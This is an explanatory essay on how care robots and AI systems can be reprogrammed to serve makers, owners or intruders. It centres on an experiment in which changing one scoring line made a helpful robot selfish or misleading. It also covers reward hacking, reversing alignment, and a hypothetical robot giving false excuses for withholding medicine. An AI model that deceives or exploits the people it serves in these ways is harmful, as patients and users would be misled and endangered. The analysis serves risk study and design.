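# How robots and AI systems can be reprogrammed to serve narrow interests

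## What can be changed in a robot, and by whom

Reprogramming a robot or an AI system means deliberately changing its goals or what it obeys. A person can do this by editing its code, settings or standing instructions, or by retraining its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Engineers do this routinely, and mostly for good reasons. The same access also lets someone make a machine serve their own interests in ways that harm the people around it. A manufacturer could make a care robot steer patients towards the company's products, and a burglar could make the same robot report when the house is empty.

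*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes how changing a single line of code turned a helpful laboratory robot into a harmful one, and who might do the same outside the laboratory. An unscrupulous manufacturer could build in harmful behaviour. If the robot has ethics settings, a user or a support engineer could choose harmful ones. A hacker could break in and rewrite the rules. These people correspond to the maker, who designs, builds and updates the system; the owner, who holds and uses it, and any technician working for the owner; and the intruder, who gains control without permission.

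### From sensing to acting

*The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) includes robot ethicist Kate Darling's definition of robots as physical objects that sense, think and act on their surroundings through motion. They do this in a loop. Software combines signals from cameras, microphones and touch sensors to estimate where the robot is and who is nearby. A planning program picks an action, and the motors carry it out. The sensors then register the result, and the loop repeats.

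*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of security research on humanoid robots, divides the systems behind this loop into seven layers. From bottom to top, they are: the physical body, sensors, data processing, the software that passes messages between programs, decision-making, applications for particular tasks, and the speech and gestures the robot uses with people. The low-level work of keeping a robot steady typically has to finish within one to ten milliseconds, while choosing what to do next can take far longer.

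Vanderelst and Winfield's robot reconsidered that choice about once a second, using what they call an ethical layer, a module that predicts the outcomes of the robot's possible actions and picks or blocks actions by a set of ethical rules. The layer lists the available actions, simulates the outcome of each, and gives each outcome a number called its desirability value. The robot takes the action with the highest value. Because prediction and scoring are separate steps, a person can change what counts as a good outcome without reducing the robot's ability to predict.

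### A robot that reminds a patient to take medicine

Brian Marquis, who has dementia, lives in Durham, New Hampshire, with his wife Brenda and a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper that Hello Robot sells for nearly $30,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot. It is programmed to remind him to exercise, eat and take his medicine, and it prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. Brenda can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries.

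*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated robot that reminds a resident to take her medicine. She can acknowledge the reminder or snooze it. If she acknowledges it but the robot detects that she has not taken the pill, the robot can remind her again, alert a care worker at once, or log the missed dose and reset its timer. Alerting a care worker protects her health but overrides her choice. Logging the missed dose respects her choice but leaves the matter until a care worker next reads the log, which happens several times a week.

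### The parts that determine what it does

The value calculation is the most direct place to intervene. Ramanayake and Nallur's program scores each action from −1 to 1 for how well it respects the resident's autonomy. Obeying her instruction scores 1, logging the missed dose 0.5 and alerting the care worker −0.7, and each further reminder subtracts another 0.1. A separate wellbeing score depends on how many doses she has missed and how much the medicine matters, from 1 for a painkiller to 3 for insulin. Changing insulin's 3 to a 1 would make the robot treat a missed dose of insulin like a missed painkiller, with no other change to the code.

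The simulated robot has two fixed rules alongside the scores. It may not disobey the user, and it must report a resident who acknowledges a reminder and then skips the medicine. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an assistive robot with nine such rules. One of them makes the robot pause an exercise session and alert a nurse if the exercises cause the patient physical trouble. Someone who can open the file could easily delete a rule like that or add another exception to it.

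Owners can adjust the robot through settings, without changing its code. Ramanayake and Nallur gave their robot three settings and tested four combinations of them: a preference for autonomy, a preference for wellbeing and a tolerance for risk. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, a robot with a strong preference for autonomy and a high tolerance for risk eventually logged the missed dose, while one with a strong preference for wellbeing eventually alerted the care worker. When the medicine was insulin, all four raised the alarm after the first broken promise. This is because the program, whatever the settings, lets the robot break a rule only where support exists in a store of example cases judged by an experienced care practitioner. An owner who wanted silence about missed insulin would therefore have to alter the cases, the rule or the scores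 as well. The simulation is simplified, and its designers say it is unfit for real use, but it shows that a setting can have limits.

Weights are harder to inspect. A care robot may use one neural network to recognise a pill bottle and another to understand speech, and neither contains a line that states its purpose. To change a network's behaviour, a person trains it further on new examples or replaces its weights. A nurse who could plausibly spot a missing rule in a printed protocol could not spot a changed weight. The Belfer Center essay describes modern AI systems as essentially black boxes, whose conclusions even a programmer with the code may be unable to explain.

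Robots that converse through a language model, a neural network that generates text, also have standing instructions that anyone can edit. The model receives these instructions, written in ordinary language, before the conversation starts. They cover what to talk about, what to refuse and whose requests to follow. Someone could add one sentence instructing the model to recommend a particular pharmacy.

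Firmware, the software inside a device that runs its hardware, lies beneath all this. Surve and colleagues warn that malicious firmware can persist through a restart and that conventional detection tools often miss it because it operates below the programs they monitor. A robot with sound rules and weights may still act wrongly if its firmware misreports its sensor readings.

The last part, the maker's cloud services, is outside the robot. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot sold by a Chinese company, and mapped a system made up of the robot, a phone app and the cloud services. Programs for speech and chat run continuously on the robot, and the update programs start before the ones that move its limbs. Whoever controls the cloud services can send new software or commands without entering the house, and may reach many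 robots at once.

### What each party can reach

The maker starts with access to everything. It writes the value calculation and the rules, picks or trains the weights, and decides which settings the owner will see. This access can continue after the robot is sold. Mayoral-Vilches observed lasting connections between the G1 and outside servers, one of them from the robot's update program. A maker needs an update link for repairs, but can also use it to change a robot's behaviour years after a customer has judged it trustworthy. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about makers who exploit naive or vulnerable users for money, and point to Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests.

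Patients may not put up much resistance to a robot's bad advice. The Belfer Center essay recounts a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot was set up to guide people badly through a building and then directed them in a simulated emergency. All 26 participants followed it. The essay also describes a hypothetical robot with big, sad eyes that asks its owner to buy it a software upgrade. The experiment supports that scenario only indirectly because it concerned escape routes, not purchases, but it suggests that people may follow a robot's bad advice even after seeing it perform poorly.

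The owner controls the robot's settings and app and has physical access to its body. On the G1, opening the chest cover gives direct access to the main control board. The owner is often not the person who lives with the robot. A care home, for example, may own a robot that a resident depends on. In the Marquis apartment, a couple, a university laboratory and a manufacturer all have some control over the same device. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* treats owners chiefly as people who might push a robot's ethics outside acceptable limits, by mistake or on purpose. Domestic abuse makes that risk more acute. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites work by Winkle and Mulvihill on how an abuser could use a household robot to watch a partner or act against them remotely. If the robot obeys its owner, an abuser who owns it could do some of this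 without reprogramming it.

An intruder starts without access and has to find a way in. One way is to exploit a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid. Another is to defeat authentication, the check that a person, device or piece of software is what it claims to be, for example with a stolen password. Surve and colleagues note that robots also stand in hospitals and shops, where strangers can walk up to them. An intruder may therefore not need a network. The most valuable target is the maker's own update server, because an intruder who controls it can reach every robot the maker can.

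Winfield considers hacking the most serious of the dangers. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), he imagines an attacker who alters the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. He is judging the worst case and does not estimate how often each kind of abuse would occur. The cars' manufacturer can change the same settings without breaking in, and is deterred mainly by the law and the risk to its reputation.

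Applied to the medicine robot, the possibilities look like this. The examples are hypothetical.

| Party | Change to the robot | Part | Who gains, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | It recommends the maker's paid health service whenever the patient reports a symptom | Standing instructions or weights, through an update | The maker gains sales; the patient pays for care she may not need |
| Owner (a care home) | It logs missed doses instead of alerting staff | Settings, rules or value calculation | The home saves staff time; the patient goes without medicine |
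| Owner (an abusive relative) | It reports the patient's visitors and conversations | Settings or standing instructions | The relative gains control; the patient loses her privacy |
| Intruder | It stops calling for help until the family pays | Remote service or firmware | The intruder collects a ransom; the patient is in danger |

### What reprogramming is not

A robot can harm people because of software mistakes or designers' misjudgments, without anyone having turned it against them. One of Ramanayake and Nallur's robots, with moderate settings, kept asking a resident to take a painkiller after she had missed two doses, and one of the two ethicists who reviewed its conduct gave it 2 out of 5. Nobody stood to gain from the repeated requests. A technician who accidentally picks the wrong setting has also made an honest mistake, although the patient may suffer the same harm as she would from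 sabotage.

Someone can also fool a robot's sensors without reprogramming it. Researchers made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45 by putting stickers on the sign. The system's code and weights did not change, and it would still have read an ordinary stop sign correctly. In the same way, a relative who throws the pill away and shows the robot an empty cup has deceived it without changing it. Voice commands are harder to classify. Surve and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers controlled voice assistants with ultrasound that people cannot hear. An intruder who uses such a command to make a robot open a door is using the robot as it is, but if the command changes a stored setting, he has reprogrammed it.

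Some systems also find loopholes in their own goals, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2018 a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he trained it with a reward for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. This does not count as reprogramming, because he did not intend the result. It would count if someone knew of such a loophole and chose the goal because of it.

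### Legitimate changes

Most reprogramming is maintenance. Makers have to change software after sale to fix vulnerabilities, and security researchers have to open robots up to find them, as Mayoral-Vilches did with his own G1. Adapting a robot to a patient is just as ordinary. Ramanayake and Nallur built their settings because expectations of a care robot differ from place to place. They suggest that one facility might want robots that put residents' autonomy first, while another would accept this only when the risk is minimal.

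Their example also shows why abuse is hard to detect by examining the machine. One manager may choose the profile that logs a missed painkiller because her residents value their independence, and another because alerts take up staff time. An inspector who examined the two robots would find them identical. To tell the cases apart, he would have to ask whom the change was meant to serve, and whether the resident or someone who speaks for her had agreed to it.

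## An experiment that made a helpful robot harmful

In 2014 the radio presenter Justin Webb asked Alan Winfield whether someone who could build an ethical robot could also build an unethical one. Winfield thought the answer was obviously yes, but had not realised how little work it would take. Vanderelst and Winfield later built a robot that helped a player win a simple game, and then rewrote one line of its code. With one version of the line the robot took the win for itself, and with another it made the player lose. A first version of their paper appeared in 2016 and the final one in 2018.

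The paper starts with an imaginary shell game, the street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. The player has a robotic assistant called Walter, whose X-ray vision reveals the ball. Walter points to the correct cup and stops the player from choosing a wrong one. To do this, Walter's program has to predict the player's next move and represent what the player wants. Both abilities would be just as useful to someone who wanted the player to lose.

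### The robots and the arena

Vanderelst and Winfield staged the game with two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall. A blue Nao was the assistant, and a red one, the player, stood in for the human. Winfield explained in *Towards ethical robots* (2015) that the laboratory had switched from small wheeled robots because humanoids are better suited to studying how people and robots interact. Vanderelst rewrote the control program from scratch for the Naos.

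The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and had two marked spots, left and right, that served as buttons. A robot pressed a button by walking onto it. Four overhead cameras tracked the robots' positions 30 times a second using reflective beads on their helmets, and a desktop computer used this data to control the robots over WiFi. The assistant therefore did not have to find the player with its own sensors.

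At the start of each trial, both robots walked to fixed starting positions. The researchers chose which button was correct and gave that information only to the assistant. They also chose which button the player would head for first, to see how the assistant responded to good and bad choices. The player then set off, while the assistant stood still until its program picked an action.

### How the ethical layer works

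A conventional robot controller breaks a goal into tasks and the tasks into movements. To deliver a package to room 221, for example, a robot has to follow a corridor and open a door. Opening the door requires it to raise its arm and turn its wrist. The ethical layer is added to this controller and checks its proposed actions before the robot moves.

In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield gave several engineering reasons for keeping this layer separate. Engineers could use the same design in many kinds of robot, and an inspector could check it without studying the rest of the controller. Different users could have different versions. The separation also puts the robot's ethical rules in one place, which makes them easier to inspect but also easier to change.

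The layer had already worked in a test with higher stakes, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017). That test also used two Naos in an arena of the same size, but one of the two positions was dangerous. The assistant's rules were based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and the robot's own survival third. When the player walked towards the danger, the assistant cut across its path and made it stop. It did this even when the player had ordered it to go to the other position, and obeyed only once the player had stopped.

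For the shell game, the researchers adapted the layer so that it ran three modules about once a second. The generation module listed five possible actions:

- do nothing
- walk to the left button
- walk to the right button
- point to the left button
- point to the right button

The prediction module then predicted the outcome of each action. It compared the player's walking direction with the direction of each button and took the closer match as the player's goal. Next it extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because both ran an obstacle-avoidance program. If the action was to point at a button, the module assumed that the player would give up its own choice and go to that button. For each action, the module produced the final positions of the player and the assistant.

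Finally, the evaluation module turned each pair of positions into a desirability value.

### Scoring an outcome

The evaluation module first calculated one value for the player and another for the assistant, using the same formula for both:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the distance in metres between a robot's predicted final position and the incorrect button, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. β and t set the shape of the curve, and Vanderelst and Winfield set them to 10 and 0.25. The value lies between 0 and 1 and rises with distance, most steeply around 25 cm, where it is 0.5. They used the same curve in their 2017 experiment to score distance from danger, and they say they chose β and t arbitrarily there and that other values give similar results.

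A player that ends on the incorrect button has d = 0, so the exponent is −10 × (0 − 0.25) = 2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12.18, q is 1/13.18, or about 0.08. If the buttons were 1 m apart, for example, a player that ended on the correct button would have d = 1, giving an exponent of −7.5 and a q of about 0.999. A player that stopped half a metre from the incorrect button would score about 0.92. The formula therefore rewards keeping away from the incorrect button, and reaching the correct one adds almost nothing to the score.

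### The line that changed

One line of the program combined the two values into the final score. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote it in three ways:

- **Ethical robot:** the final score is the player's value.
- **Competitive robot:** the final score is the assistant's own value. The 2016 version of the paper calls this robot "egoistic".
- **Aggressive robot:** the final score is the player's value with a minus sign in front of it.

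The rest of the code stayed the same, including the part that predicts what the player will do.

The table below applies the three lines to a player who is heading for the incorrect button. It again assumes that the buttons are 1 m apart, and also that the assistant is waiting 0.8 m from each and can reach either before the player does. These distances are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

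| Assistant's action | Where the player ends | Ethical score | Competitive score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Incorrect button | 0.08 | 0.996 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | Incorrect button | 0.08 | **0.999** | −0.08 |
| Walk to the incorrect button | Half a metre short of it | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | Correct button | **0.999** | 0.996 | −0.999 |
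| Point to the incorrect button | Incorrect button | 0.08 | 0.996 | −0.08 |

The ethical robot's best action is to point to the correct button. Its second-best action is to stand in the player's way, because this keeps the player off the incorrect button but doesn't direct the player to the correct one.

The minus sign reverses this order. Pointing to the correct button becomes the worst action, at −0.999. Three actions now share the highest score, −0.08, and all three leave the player on the incorrect button. If the player had set off for the correct button, doing nothing would score −0.999 and pointing to the incorrect button would score −0.08, so the aggressive robot would point to the incorrect one. It needs no new information or skill to do this, because the ethical robot makes the same prediction about where pointing will send the player.

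The competitive robot's scores barely depend on the player. Its best action is to walk to the correct button, but standing still scores only 0.003 less. The layer acts only if the highest and lowest of the five scores differ by more than 0.2, and in this example they differ by about 0.92 whichever line of code is in place. In 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield had used a stricter rule, under which the best action had to beat the second-best by at least 0.2, to stop the robot from switching back and forth over trivial differences. Under that rule, the competitive robot in this example would have stayed where it was. The one-line change that made the robot selfish therefore worked partly because of how the rest of the layer was set up.

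### What the robots did

Vanderelst and Winfield tested each robot with a player that started towards the correct button and with one that started towards the incorrect button. They plotted the paths from three runs for each of these six conditions.

The ethical robot did nothing when the player started towards the correct button, and the player reached it. When the player started towards the incorrect one, the robot waved its arms to point out the correct button, and the player changed direction and won.

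The competitive robot walked to the correct button whichever button the player was heading for. If the player was heading for the correct one, the robot blocked its way. If the player was heading for the incorrect one, the robot gave no warning, so the player carried on and lost.

The aggressive robot never went to a button. When the player started towards the correct one, the robot pointed to the other, and the player turned round and lost. When the player had already chosen the incorrect one, the robot did nothing. Walking to the correct button or pointing to the incorrect one would have scored the same as standing still, so the formula alone does not explain why it stood still. The paper does not state how the program settles ties.

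According to the paper, the aggressive behaviour only makes the player lose and brings no advantage to Walter or its creator. This was true in the laboratory game, where nobody collected the player's losses. In the story's shell game, however, the swindler keeps the money the player loses, so he would have reason to pay someone to add the minus sign. The competitive robot is the more obvious way to profit, but a victim would find the aggressive one harder to recognise because its bad advice looks like help.

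### How far the result reaches

Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising", since the robot needs the same predictions to help as to harm. Their experiment provides a working example, in which changing one line of code was enough to make the robot harmful. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield puts the change at less than one line, which fits the aggressive robot because only a minus sign distinguishes it from the ethical one.

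Such a change could also happen by accident. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, calls the ethics of the Nao that followed Asimov's laws "extremely fragile". It points out that a typing error could completely reverse the robot's priorities and the program would still run.

The "ethical" robot was ethical only in the narrow sense that it kept one player away from one button. In an article on Robohub about the wheeled robots they used in 2014, Winfield and his colleagues had claimed only to have built a "minimally ethical" robot, not one that an ethicist would necessarily accept. When two stand-ins for humans were in danger at once, that robot sometimes dithered between them and rescued neither.

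A more serious limitation is that the player was a robot that had no choice but to obey. It went to its first choice unless the assistant pointed elsewhere or blocked the way. The prediction module assumed that the player would follow the assistant's pointing, and the researchers had programmed the player to do so. A person might hesitate, or stop trusting the assistant after losing once. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes other trials in which the two robots could exchange a few words. The assistant called out "danger!", and if the player replied that it had understood, the assistant let it carry on. The shell game had no such exchange, so the player could not question the advice.

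There is some reason to think that people would comply too. Everyone in the Georgia Tech evacuation experiment followed the robot, including the half or so who had already seen it perform poorly. But they were under pressure to leave a building, whereas people in a betting game would see the result of each piece of advice before deciding whether to follow the next. The shell-game experiment does not show how often the trick would work on a person. The paper plots three runs per condition, which is enough to show that the altered code does what its formula implies, but it gives no success rates.

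The researchers also had all the advantages of a robot's maker. Vanderelst had written the control program, so he knew which line to change and had permission to change it. Nobody tried to break into the robot or tested whether an owner could have made the change through a settings menu. An intruder would have to get in and then find the right line, possibly without a readable copy of the program. A reader of Winfield's blog post about the experiment asked whether the change would be so easy in compiled code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. The experiment does not answer that question or show how hard it is to get full access, only how little a person who has it needs to change.

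Other readers of Vanderelst and Winfield's work objected to the design. One argued that no sensible engineer would put a robot's entire ethics into a single value. He proposed a separate processor, wired directly to the motors, that would shut them down whenever a predicted movement would hurt a person. The aggressive robot did its harm by pointing, so that check alone would not have stopped it, but he also wanted other independent checks, including one that predicts whether an action will deceive someone. Another reader suggested scoring ethics and effectiveness together, so that reversing the score would also make the robot bad at achieving its harmful aim.

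These proposals are only sketches, but they show why changing one line of code was enough. The ethical layer reduced every consideration to one number, and no other part of the robot checked that number before the robot acted. If a robot had several independent checks, someone who wanted to corrupt it would have to find and alter each one. A robot controlled by a trained neural network may have no such line, and whether it can be changed as easily is a separate question.

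## Does building ethical machines make harmful ones easier?

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude from their shell game that building ethical robots "inevitably enables" people to build unethical ones. If they are right, making a care robot better at looking after people always makes it a better tool for exploiting them too. They also make the stronger claim that explicit ethical rules make a robot easier to turn against people. Their experiment supports the general conclusion much better than it supports the stronger claim.

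### The shared-machinery argument

The general conclusion rests on four steps:

1. To help a person, a robot has to predict what she will do and how its own actions will affect her. It also has to know what she wants.
2. The same predictions and knowledge would let it exploit or hurt her.
3. A helpful robot and a harmful one can therefore be identical except in how they score the outcomes they predict.
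4. Whoever controls the scoring controls everything the robot can predict and do.

The robot chooses the action a with the highest V(P(a)), where P(a) is the action's predicted outcome and V is the score for that outcome. Someone can change how the robot scores outcomes (V) without changing how it predicts them (P), as with the minus sign in the shell game.

Suppose a resident agrees to one request in five on average, but to four in five just after her daughter calls. A care robot that learns this pattern can wait for the call before reminding her to take her tablets. If someone changes its scoring to reward sales, it can wait for the same call before offering her a subscription. It will then succeed four times as often as a robot that asks at random. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the problem to grow as robots improve. They write that hurting people effectively requires knowing their weaknesses,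 preferences, desires and emotions, and that ethical robots will eventually need a basic understanding of all of these.

The fourth step is limited because changing the score gives a person control only over what the robot can already predict and do. The shell-game robot predicted where two robots would end up, so no change to its score could have made it steal a password. An abuser could do far more with a care robot that keeps track of a resident's habits, worries and visitors.

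West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, make a similar argument about language models. Alignment means getting an AI system to follow the goals and values that people intend. Knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, they argue, so alignment gives a model a sharper distinction between the two. Once that distinction is separate from everything else the model has learned, it may be easier for someone to reverse the model's behaviour without changing it in other ways. This goes further than the shared-machinery argument because it implies that improving a model's ethics makes them easier to reverse. The paper is an opinion article, and West and Aydin ask other researchers to formalise and investigate the idea.

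Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reach a related conclusion by considering obedience instead of knowledge. A would-be dictator could use a hypothetical AI system that surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work to take power only if it reliably did what he wanted, so successful alignment would also make it more useful to him. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but they consider this a tradeoff that depends on the circumstances and argue that some approaches could in principle avoid it. For example, a robot that refuses harmful orders is less useful to a malicious owner than one that always obeys, although this doesn't protect against someone who can delete the refusal.

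### Are explicit rules a special weakness?

Vanderelst and Winfield's stronger claim is that explicit ethical rules make a robot "uniquely vulnerable" to hacking, because they concentrate control of its behaviour in a few places. They accept that an intruder can break into a driverless car that has no ethical rules, but they think it would be far harder to turn that car into a weapon.

This is plausible for the robot they built. To make an ordinary robot chase people, an intruder might have to write software that finds a person, predicts her movements and steers towards her. An ethical robot already has that software, so he would only have to change the score.

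However, many ordinary robots have the same weakness. A driverless car without an ethical layer still has to detect pedestrians and predict where they will walk to avoid them. Its planning software may score every possible path, with a heavy penalty for passing close to a person. Reversing that penalty could have much the same effect as reversing an ethical score. The risk therefore depends on whether a robot scores outcomes in one place, which it can do without any ethical rules.

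Vanderelst and Winfield's claim that ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable is a conjecture, because all three versions of the robot in their experiment had an ethical layer. A direct test would give attackers equal access to two robots that do the same job, one with explicit ethical rules and one without, and measure how long they took to make each robot dangerous.

### How Winfield changed his mind

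The claim does not appear in the first version of the paper, from June 2016. Vanderelst and Winfield were still "advocating for ethical robots" and called for serious efforts to stop unscrupulous designers from building unethical ones. They did warn that without legislation, developing ethical robots would increase the risk of malpractice.

That August, Winfield wrote on Robohub that people should build ethical robots because the benefits "far outweigh the risks". He thought there might be no choice in some applications, such as driverless cars. To guard against hacking, he proposed that a robot should have to get a cryptographic "ethics ticket" from an authentication server before it could switch on its ethical functions. His view of authentication was more hopeful than that of the paper, which had already expressed doubt that it would deter determined hackers.

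In February 2018 he wrote on Robohub that he was now "not so sure" the benefits outweighed the risks. Even with strong governance, he and Vanderelst now had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, which can injure or kill if they fail. He gave driverless cars as an example of where not to do it, though in 2016 he had said there might be no choice in their case.

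Both versions of the paper report the same experiment, so no new laboratory result explains the change. The final version adds a longer assessment of the risks, including that security researchers had already hacked cars and that attackers might steal the keys that protect a robot's rules. A reader who thinks such attacks are unlikely or preventable can therefore accept the experiment's results and still agree with Winfield's 2016 position.

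Winfield restated his position in 2019 in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, in which eight authors answer a critique of the field by van Wynsberghe and Robbins. He uses "artificial moral agent" to mean a machine that makes decisions using explicit ethical rules. He agreed with the critics that such machines are not inevitable, and wrote that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. He valued them for the scientific study of moral behaviour but remained sceptical about using them in the real world. If they ever became practical, he wanted a public consultation first, followed by tougher testing and closer oversight than other robots receive. He had no such doubts about machines that behave well because of careful design, without ethical reasoning of their own, and called them "a good thing".

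He also softened the claim about vulnerability. He described the few lines of code that hold a robot's ethics as a "single point of vulnerability", but now called such robots "unusually" rather than uniquely vulnerable, because the consequences of compromised rules would be so dangerous. Those consequences are a reason to worry more about an attack, but they do not show that an attack would be easier.

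### Corruption among the risks of machine ethics

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, weigh the danger of corruption against the reasons for building ethical machines. They distinguish between a machine that behaves acceptably and one that reasons about ethics. A cash machine behaves acceptably without such reasoning because its designers considered fraud in advance and made it pay out only a limited sum, and only to someone with a valid card and PIN. A factory system that must stop whenever a person walks onto the production floor may need sophisticated sensors, but its designers can also write that rule in advance.

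They argue that ethical reasoning becomes useful when designers cannot write a complete rule or list every situation in advance. A healthcare robot, for example, may have to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse medicine in a combination of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

Cave and colleagues list four kinds of risk. Ethical machines could fail or be turned into unethical ones, impose one group's values on everyone, acquire moral claims of their own, or weaken people's moral judgement. A machine can fail without malice, by overlooking a person it should protect or by learning a bad principle from flawed examples. Malicious designers, hackers and coding errors can all corrupt it. On corruption, they cite Vanderelst and Winfield and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a position paper which warns that people can build AI systems to behave unethically or induce them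 to do so later.

They also raise a danger that the shell game did not include. Ethical reasoning could let a machine explain its decisions so that people could challenge them, but someone could use a corrupted machine's explanations to make people accept serious wrongdoing. A robot that withheld a resident's medicine to save its owner money could tell her family that it was respecting her independence. This extends the shared-machinery argument, because a machine could use the same ability to give good reasons or convincing excuses.

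Cave and colleagues leave open whether ethical reasoning makes machines more or less secure. They think it might make existing systems more resilient, but that the reasoning itself is "perhaps even especially vulnerable". They conclude that the case for building ethical machines holds only if people can manage the risks, either with technical solutions or with regulations that restrict automated moral reasoning to low-risk settings. That restriction would lose some of the benefit, since difficult conflicts between a patient's health and her wishes can arise where the stakes are high.

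### Other robots can be misused too

Anyone can misuse a capable robot, and hackers have broken into robots that have no ethical rules. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Erica Neely points out that a person can drop a heavy object from a window onto someone's head, yet nobody tries to make all objects light. Her co-author Adam Poulsen writes that possible misuse is not a good reason to stop research on ethical machines. Winfield could agree, because he supports the research and his doubts are about using the machines in the world.

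Vanderelst and Winfield could also accept Neely's point and still ask what an ethical layer adds to the danger. That depends on what information the robot would have anyway. A driverless car has to predict pedestrians' movements regardless, so an ethical layer may give an abuser little that is new. A robot that only fetches and carries doesn't need information about which subjects upset a resident or when she tends to give in. If its designers add this information to make it more considerate, they also make it more useful to someone who wants to manipulate her. The danger would be just as great if a company added the same information purely for marketing.

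### Spreading the rules over several checks

Designers could remove the single point of vulnerability by using several independent checks, as one critic of the shell-game robot suggested. Poulsen describes a wheelchair with a similar design. It can make the ethical decision to favour an impatient user's independence and let her control the steering and speed. If she is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks her out of the controls and drives itself again. Safety always takes priority, so a person who corrupted the ethical decision would still have to defeat the collision check.

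The protection depends on how independent the checks are. Suppose an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of defeating each of three checks. If these chances are independent, his chance of defeating all three is one in a thousand. If one stolen update key opens all three, his chance is one in ten again. A maker that already holds the key can defeat them all at will. Collision sensors also protect only against collisions, so they would not help a user whose corrupted wheelchair won't go to the telephone.

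Separate checks therefore weaken the claim that ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable, since designers do not have to put all the rules in one place. They do less to answer the shared-machinery argument, because a check that predicts whether an action will hurt someone contains knowledge that an abuser could use to hurt them.

### What happens without ethical rules

Leaving ethics out of machines can also hurt people. Fabio Fossa, another co-author of the *Responses*, imagines a weak but mentally competent patient who decides to stop eating. A robot with only safety rules keeps feeding her, gently but against her will. Susan and Michael Anderson describe a robot that pushes over a small child in its care to keep him out of the path of a speeding car. A robot with a simple rule against hurting children would let him run into the road. The Andersons also point to the shortage of human carers,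 and warn that machines will act on their own without ethical constraints unless people insist on those constraints.

Some researchers would forbid machines to act on their own wherever people disagree about the right thing to do. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that this would also mean losing all the benefits the machines could bring.

Vanderelst and Winfield's proposed safeguard has the same problem. In the 2016 version, a robot that failed to authenticate its ethical rules would stop working, but in the 2018 version it would keep working without them. If Fossa's robot had ethical rules and the 2018 safeguard, an intruder could make it feed the patient against her will without rewriting anything, possibly just by blocking its connection to the server.

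Weighing these harms against the risk of corruption requires numbers. Suppose ethical rules would save ten lives a year across a fleet of cars, and an attack that exploited them would kill 10,000 people. The rules would still save lives on balance if the yearly probability of such an attack were below one in a thousand. The calculation should count only attacks that would have failed against the same cars without the rules. Neither Vanderelst and Winfield nor their critics in the *Responses* estimate these quantities, so their disagreement rests largely on judgement.

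### People can be corrupted too

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) compares the risk of building an autonomous machine to the risk of raising a child to become an autonomous adult. People accept that anyone may turn out badly. The Andersons add that designers can build machines without the human tendency to favour oneself and one's own group. Neely sees a double standard in assuming that most strangers will behave well but complex machines will not.

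*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* also argues that an ethical machine would not reprogram itself to escape its ethics, because that would be unethical. But other people could still reprogram it. A nurse whose manager tells her to withhold medicine can refuse or report him. A robot like the one in the shell game could refuse only through its value calculation, which an abuser would replace.

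Corruption also spreads much faster through software. A single update could change a thousand care robots overnight, whereas someone trying to corrupt the human carers of a thousand residents would have to win over many people, any of whom might report him. Cave and colleagues make a similar point about honest mistakes. A minor error becomes serious when every car from a large manufacturer repeats it, and people have had more practice predicting and managing human mistakes than machine ones.

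This answers the comparison with people, but it is not an argument against ethical rules in particular. An update that disabled the brakes would spread through a fleet just as quickly as one that reversed the cars' ethical rules. The maker could use the same channel to repair every car.

### The claim that survives

The shared-machinery argument holds only if a robot has to know more about people in order to treat them well than it would otherwise know. That extra knowledge lets anyone who controls the robot's scoring do more harm. If the robot would have the knowledge anyway, ethical rules add little to the danger. In either case, a person still has to gain control of the scoring and want to abuse it.

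The claim of unique vulnerability holds, at most, for designs like the shell-game robot, in which one score governs everything and nothing else checks the result. That is a good reason to keep such designs out of cars, but not an objection to every machine with ethical rules.

Designers can't always avoid this risk by leaving out ethical rules. They must decide what a medicine robot does when a resident skips her insulin, even if they decide it should do nothing. Any choice puts either her health or her independence first, and someone with access to the code can change the robot's response whether or not it was labelled an ethical rule.

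## Should owners be able to adjust a machine's ethics?

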